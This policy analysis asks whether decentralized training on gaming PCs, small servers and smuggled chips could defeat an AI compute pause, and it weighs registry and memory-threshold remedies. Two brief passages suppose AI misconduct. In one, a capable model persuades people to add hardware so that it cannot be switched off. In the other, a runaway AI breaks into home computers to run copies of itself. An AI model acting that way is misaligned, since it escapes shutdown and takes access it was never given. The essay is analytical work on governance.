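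Investigators can find an open project without special detection methods because its organizers have to recruit contributors, publish software and show that the model is improving. If the run is permissionless, investigators can also join it themselves. In Covenant-72B, for example, an investigator could have used the shared cloud storage to watch who was contributing, then asked the storage company for the account holders' names.

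A training run is easy to stop if it has a center, which Kryś and colleagues describe as either a server that all updates pass through or an organization that assigns work and keeps track of the nodes. Most networks have at least one of these. Training of Pluralis-8B would have stopped as soon as Pluralis switched off its own stages of the model. In a true peer-to-peer network, the nodes would coordinate among themselves, check one another's work and replace any that left, so the authorities would have no obvious person or server to act against. No network was fully peer-to-peer by 2025, but Prime Intellect had named this as a goal.

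A network can also outlast its organizer. Bittensor's participants restarted Covenant AI's system without its founder. That was legal, but a ban would make it harder to recruit participants, rent servers and sell tokens.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) considers what would happen if such a network trained a dangerous model. A few people can shut down a data center, but a decentralized model would keep running as long as enough machines stayed online to hold all its parts. Participants who earned money from it would be reluctant to leave, and high earnings would attract newcomers. A capable model might also persuade people to add more hardware. Long calls this the No-Off Problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of decentralized training.

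In an emergency, a government could join the network and deliberately submit bad gradients. Long thinks this could work if the network checks only a sample of contributions and requires a deposit that participants lose if they cheat. A government could afford to lose many deposits. The attack would fail if the network could verify everyone's work with little computation, and the only option left might be to physically disrupt the communications infrastructure. Current networks are probably more fragile, as the quick collapse of Macrocosmos's open run in 2025 suggests.

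Long nevertheless argues that decentralized training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. Outsiders could examine the training data and methods, which companies usually keep secret, so it would be harder to hide dangerous behavior in a model. Developers who shared ownership of a model would have less reason to race each other. In Long's design, no participant can extract the complete model, so no one could remove its safeguards or otherwise change it without the others' consent.

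Long founded Pluralis and so has an interest in this conclusion. The argument that openness helps with inspection is reasonable, but seeing a danger doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. Shared ownership could even make stopping it harder if most owners wanted to continue. The protection against tampering also depends on keeping the complete model from participants, but in methods such as DiLoCo every replica has a full copy.

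The authorities could enforce a temporary pause without removing every node. DiLoCo can tolerate the loss of many replicas, but the remaining ones have to do all the work. If arrests, blocked payments and closures of known servers removed 90% of a pool's computing power, a run planned for 100 days would take nearly three years at the same efficiency.

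## Whether leakage defeats a pause limited to industrial compute

The argument that leakage would defeat a pause on industrial compute has five premises:

1. Enough hardware lies outside the registry.
2. People can pool it for training.
3. Its owners would do so during a pause.
4. The pool could train the kind of model that the pause is supposed to prevent.
5. The authorities could not stop it in time.

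All five conditions must hold for the same hardware, but the evidence for them comes from different machines. For example, gaming PCs are the most numerous, but the largest decentralized run used data-center chips.

| | Gaming PCs | Small professional servers | Hidden AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough hardware? | yes, but organizers have reached very little of it | probably | yes |
| Can people pool it? | yes, for models of about 8 billion parameters so far | yes, probably for much larger models | little need, if the chips stand together |
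| Would owners take part? | few without pay | yes, if one organization buys the servers | yes, they are already breaking the rules |
| Could it match the frontier? | not soon | not soon | perhaps, over several years |
| Could authorities stop it? | usually, if the project recruits openly | not reliably, if the network is small | only with good records of chip sales |

The argument that leakage defeats a pause is weakest for gaming PCs, the hardware people usually have in mind when they make it. It is stronger for an organization that buys small servers or hides AI chips, but that organization needs money and secrecy, and better records of chip sales would hinder it.

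Experts' doubts about pooling have partly held up. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in March 2025, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil called it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Every connection adds a delay, light travels through optical fiber at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and the internet is slow and unreliable. Delays have mattered less than this suggests, because nodes can now train for many minutes between data exchanges. But Erdil was right about frontier models, whose training runs still use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralized run.

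Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate compute, told Transformer that fears about decentralized training were overstated, because only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier run, even one split across several sites. They added that anyone secretly linking many small sites would have to lay large amounts of optical fiber, which governments would notice. The ownership argument still applies to frontier runs, but the fiber argument no longer applies to smaller ones, since Rahman's simulated networks use ordinary broadband.

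Epoch AI doubts that pools will reach the frontier this decade, but thinks they limit what regulation can do. Governments that enforce a rule only at large data centers can't apply it to models small enough for a pool to train. Better chips and algorithms will keep increasing the size of model a pool can train, and Epoch AI expects decentralized runs not to trail very far behind the frontier. Data-center inspections might therefore be enough to enforce a ban on training above 10^26 FLOP, but not a ban with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

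### Leakage and the compute that a pause leaves running

A 90–99% cut would leave 1–10% of the world's compute running, or 420,000 to 4.2 million of the about 42 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2026. The table compares this remainder with the effective capacity of several sources of leakage.

| Source | Effective capacity in H100s | Share of what a 99% cut leaves | Share of what a 90% cut leaves |
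|---|---|---|---|
| One million gaming cards, middle case | 2,100 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| One million gaming cards, high case | 56,000 | 13% | 1.3% |
| All 200 million gaming GPUs, middle-case losses | 240,000 | 57% | 6% |
| All small professional servers, at 10% training efficiency | 42,000 | 10% | 1% |
| AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 157% | 16% |

The row for all gaming GPUs greatly overstates their usable capacity, because nobody could recruit every owner and a pool that large would lose more than 90% of its training efficiency. The table counts smuggled chips in full because most are probably in ordinary data centers. They matter far more than any realistic pool of gaming cards.

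Buterin's target already exempts home computers, so most leakage would come from compute that the plan leaves available anyway. Leakage would add to that remainder only if governments also let selected data centers keep working, and those data centers could then be the bigger risk. A 99% cut would leave 420,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a larger cluster than any single data center of late 2025. A pause therefore has to limit both the total compute and how much of the remainder anyone can use for one run.

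Leakage can easily break such a limit. In Rahman's simulations, two servers with 16 H100s each, linked by ordinary broadband, exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP within two years. Seven slightly more modern servers, costing $6.3 million, match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. But a model trained above the limit is not necessarily dangerous. Llama 3.1-405B used 38 times the treaty's limit in 2024, and anyone can download it. Leakage therefore doesn't at first defeat a pause meant to stop anyone from training a model beyond the frontier, though a well-funded organization probably could defeat one meant to stop every run above 10^24 FLOP.

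### A one-year pause and a ten-year pause

The longer a pause lasts, the less hardware it takes to train a given model, because algorithms and chips improve. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a frontier run takes F = 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the pause begins, and that a pool of one million gaming cards delivers P = 2.3 × 10^25 effective FLOP a year, as in the middle case. If algorithms improve by a factor of s each year and cards by 6%, a year-long run that starts t years into the pause achieves

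(P / F) × (1.06 × s)^t

of the original frontier run. At the start, this is about 4.5%. Rahman assumes that algorithms would improve 1.5-fold a year under a strict treaty and puts the current rate at threefold.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Run during a one-year pause | Run in the last year of a ten-year pause | Years until the pool matches the original frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 of the original frontier | 0.08 | 53 |
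| 1.5-fold | 0.045 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 3-fold | 0.045 | 1,500 | 2.7 |

With 1.5-fold improvement, matching the original frontier in the last year of a ten-year pause would take 340,000 cards instead of 22 million. With threefold improvement it would take about 660, not many more than the 612 computers whose owners applied to join Pluralis-8B.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions about the pool. In the high case, a million of the best gaming cards would slightly exceed the original frontier run within the first year, but the organizers would need one in six of all such cards, and almost nothing could go wrong. In the low case, with 1.5-fold improvement, the pool would need about 13 years to match that run. The model also assumes that a new algorithm helps a scattered pool as much as a data center, which may not be true.

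*d/acc* proposes a pause of only one to two years, so its plan is the least exposed to these effects. Buterin thinks this is long enough to be useful because a year of emergency effort can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. But his warning that a laptop can do what a supercomputer did five years earlier seems too pessimistic about training. The extrapolated frontier cluster of late 2026 trains about 80 million times as fast as a laptop that sustains 10 trillion FLOP per second. To close that gap in five years, chips and algorithms together would have to improve about 38-fold a year, and Rahman's figures for current progress multiply to about fourfold a year. The warning is more plausible for running a finished model, which takes far less computing than training one.

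Plan A would restrict AI for much longer. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains its reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. At the end of 2026, 1.5% of the world's AI chips would be about 630,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 300 times the effective capacity of a million gaming cards in the middle case. If AI Futures Project is right about the secret project, gaming PCs shouldn't be a serious problem in the early years.

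Alexander accepts that this would change once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Neither country could then be sure that the other wasn't hiding a few scattered supercomputers, so an agreement that relies on checking would become impossible. Under Plan A, the necessary safety research would be finished before then. But Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project, note that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to make AI systems reliably safe. The pause would become harder to enforce the longer the research took.

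### Higher prices for unregistered compute

A pause would make unregistered compute scarce, which could raise its price enough to attract owners who would never volunteer it. American export controls on chips offer a precedent. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the median estimate of smuggling into China rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, when the United States tightened its controls. Smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Journalists found roughly 70 to 100 sellers, many of them small, although some companies allegedly diverted tens of thousands of chips each.

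Public allegations of smuggling account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But the comparison with a pause is imperfect, because selling smuggled chips is legal inside China. If China joined a pause, sellers would have to hide from their own government too.

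Gaming PCs would be a more expensive source of compute. If an organizer paid a million owners what Ethereum mining used to earn, for the 60% of the time that their cards were available, the bill would be $630,000 to $940,000 a day. That would buy the effective capacity of 2,100 H100s, at about $12 to $19 an hour per H100. One H100's worth of capacity costs about $3 an hour at the rental price of the B200 servers used for Covenant-72B, so gaming cards would cost four to six times as much as ordinary data-center compute. Rahman estimates that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much on small servers as in one cluster. As prices rose, buyers would probably turn to smuggled chips and small servers before gaming PCs.

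### Better algorithms

A pause would slow progress in algorithms by taking away the hardware that researchers use for large experiments. It couldn't remove what they already know, and one employee could pass on a method that took thousands of chips to discover. Plan A would require companies to publish their research. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a way to spread power, because any company with enough compute could then build a comparable AI. The published research would also help anyone running an illegal pool.

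A limit on large clusters also wouldn't stop small experiments, which could continue on individual home computers without pooling. At 30% of its peak speed, an RTX 4090 can perform about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP in ten days, enough to train a model with 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens. That model would be larger than those in many of the early DiLoCo experiments, and a thousand volunteers could each test a different idea at this scale. These experiments couldn't replace a company's research, because the value of some methods only becomes clear in much larger models.

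### Existing models and uses other than pretraining

An organizer doesn't have to train a model from scratch. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends continued. If a pause began after that, a pool would start with a model it could not have pretrained itself. Plan A would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, but it does not include a search for copies of old ones.

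The draft treaty addresses this danger by setting a stricter limit for fine-tuning, 10^23 FLOP. A legal server with 16 H100s would reach this limit in about 73 days at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume. The middle-case pool of a million gaming cards would deliver that much effective compute in about 38 hours. Reinforcement learning would suit both the server and the pool, because generating attempts needs little communication. Transformer warned in 2025 that a shift toward reinforcement learning could make training harder to monitor, though Erdil cautioned that researchers understood reinforcement learning less well than pretraining. It is still unclear how much a pool could improve a model this way before the original model's limitations prevented further gains.

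Pools can also produce training text for other models, as Prime Intellect did in its SYNTHETIC-2 project, or run AI agents. Consumer hardware loses much less of its nominal speed on these tasks than in training, because the devices don't have to combine their updates. Gaming GPUs together have a peak speed of about 6.8 million H100-equivalents. A 90% cut in industrial compute would leave 4.2 million, so gaming GPUs would then have more than half of the combined total.

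In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests that cutting compute 10- to 100-fold could decide whether people win a fast-moving fight against a runaway AI. But the cut would be much smaller than planned if the AI could break into home computers and run copies of itself that fit in their memory. Better computer security, which Buterin also recommends, would be a more useful defense against this than a registry.

### Adding a memory threshold

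The original 2025 version of the draft treaty limited unregistered clusters only by speed. This left a loophole for older chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty 80-gigabyte A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so they would have stayed below the limit, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as the H100s. In April 2026, MIRI added the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

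The new limit shrinks the largest model that fits on one unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An organization that wants a bigger model has to split it across nodes. Rahman finds that a 10^25 FLOP run would then need about five times as many nodes to reach the same quality and would cost about 50% more. MIRI's earlier summary of the research put the cost at nearly double.

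The extra nodes probably matter more than the extra money. A 50% increase on the original $31 million adds about $15 million, which wouldn't stop a determined organization. But going from 34 nodes to 170 requires more sites and staff. If each node needed one person, and each person had a 1% chance of reporting the operation, the chance of at least one report would rise from 29% to 82%.

The change does not affect the smallest violations. Rahman's cheapest way to exceed 10^24 FLOP uses two nodes, each with 16 H100s and exactly the permitted amount of memory. Making that run more difficult would require a lower limit on speed and memory together, which would bring more of the ordinary servers used for research into the registry.

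The burden on ordinary owners depends on how the limit is worded. Rahman expects workstations with four to eight GPUs and servers with eight H100s (640 gigabytes) to stay well below it. Rahman also exempts the clusters that film studios use for graphics, because their cards use cheaper memory than AI chips. MIRI likewise describes the limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind, but its definition covers all "accelerator memory".

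On the broad reading, 54 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed the limit. Three Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each might too, although their combined speed is only about a tenth of an H100's. On the narrow reading, neither would count, and someone could keep 95 RTX 4090s in one room before reaching the speed limit. The narrow reading would be fairer to hobbyists, but it would let the owner of a former mining warehouse keep many more cards without registering.

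### Limits on consumer hardware

Plan A exempts today's phones and PCs because a frontier run would need 5–10% of them, too many for anyone to enlist secretly. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could change if AI caused an economic boom and factories produced far more consumer devices. An organization might then obtain hardware equal to 5–10% of the 2026 total without attracting attention. Plan A calls for action if production is heading for about twice its current level, which on current trends would happen in the mid-2030s.

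One measure is cap-and-trade. Governments would limit how much computing power manufacturers could sell each year and issue tradable permits for that amount. Customers would pay higher prices, but they wouldn't need a license to own a laptop. The other measure is to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Governments could combine the two by capping sales of current chips but not of redesigned ones.

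As algorithms improved, governments would have to keep lowering a trigger based on production. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, the share of 2026's devices needed to train the same model would fall from 5–10% to 0.13–0.26% within nine years, even if production never grew. A cap would also work slowly, because people would keep the devices they already had.

Redesigning chips to prevent training would also be difficult. Nvidia already makes its gaming cards run at half speed in the mode that training usually needs, so manufacturers can make training less attractive without ruining a card for games. But many customers want to run AI models at home, and a chip that can run a model can also generate attempts for reinforcement learning. A ban on chips that can train would not prevent that part of the work.

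### Does each remedy lead to more control over ordinary devices?

Critics of chip regulation object that closing each gap requires control over smaller and more ordinary hardware. A registry starts with data centers, then adds small servers, old mining rigs and perhaps the production of laptops. Better algorithms extend this process by making smaller machines more useful. Rahman describes two tools that could take it further: chips that stop working unless the authorities renew a license, and chips that exchange data at high speed only with an approved group. On gaming cards, the first would amount to the kill switch that Buterin wants to avoid. The second might not work, since low-communication training is designed to work without fast links.

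Astral Codex Ten replies that governments already regulate many products this way without becoming dictatorships. American factories and pharmacies that handle the anxiety drug Xanax must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14. Chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. Astral Codex Ten estimates that chipmaking would go from about average to the top 5% of American industries in how heavily it is regulated. In January 2026, the US government had already required chipmakers to check their customers' identities, and few people objected.

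The comparison is convincing for factories and data centers, which would carry most of the burden under Plan A, but less convincing for hardware that people already own. Alexander also mentions the ban on cocaine, which led to police raids and street searches because officials had to look for something millions of people could hide. A government that tried to stop people from training AI on their own PCs would face a similar problem. Plan A avoids this by not searching homes and accepting some leakage.

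Plan A's lack of privacy could also increase leakage by giving people a reason to buy their own hardware and support illegal open models. A July 2026 critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan's registered data centers would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI systems, in readable form. The plan promises that companies would not store some of this data, but the full guarantee would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and the critique finds no mechanism to make governments keep the promise. With new open-weight models banned, people who wanted an up-to-date AI would have to use these monitored computers or break the law.

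In a reply below the critique, a member of AI Futures Project argued that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI and the public would know less about it. The member also conceded that governments could adopt the plan and then drop its privacy protections, and suggested that the plan could still work without the ban on open-weight models and with stronger privacy guarantees for much more of the hardware.

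The dispute is harder to settle for a long pause. Alexander acknowledges in *Introducing Plan A* that completely stopping dangerous AI from becoming cheaper to train could require authoritarian-looking measures or a general economic slowdown. Under Plan A, the pause would ideally end before such measures became necessary.
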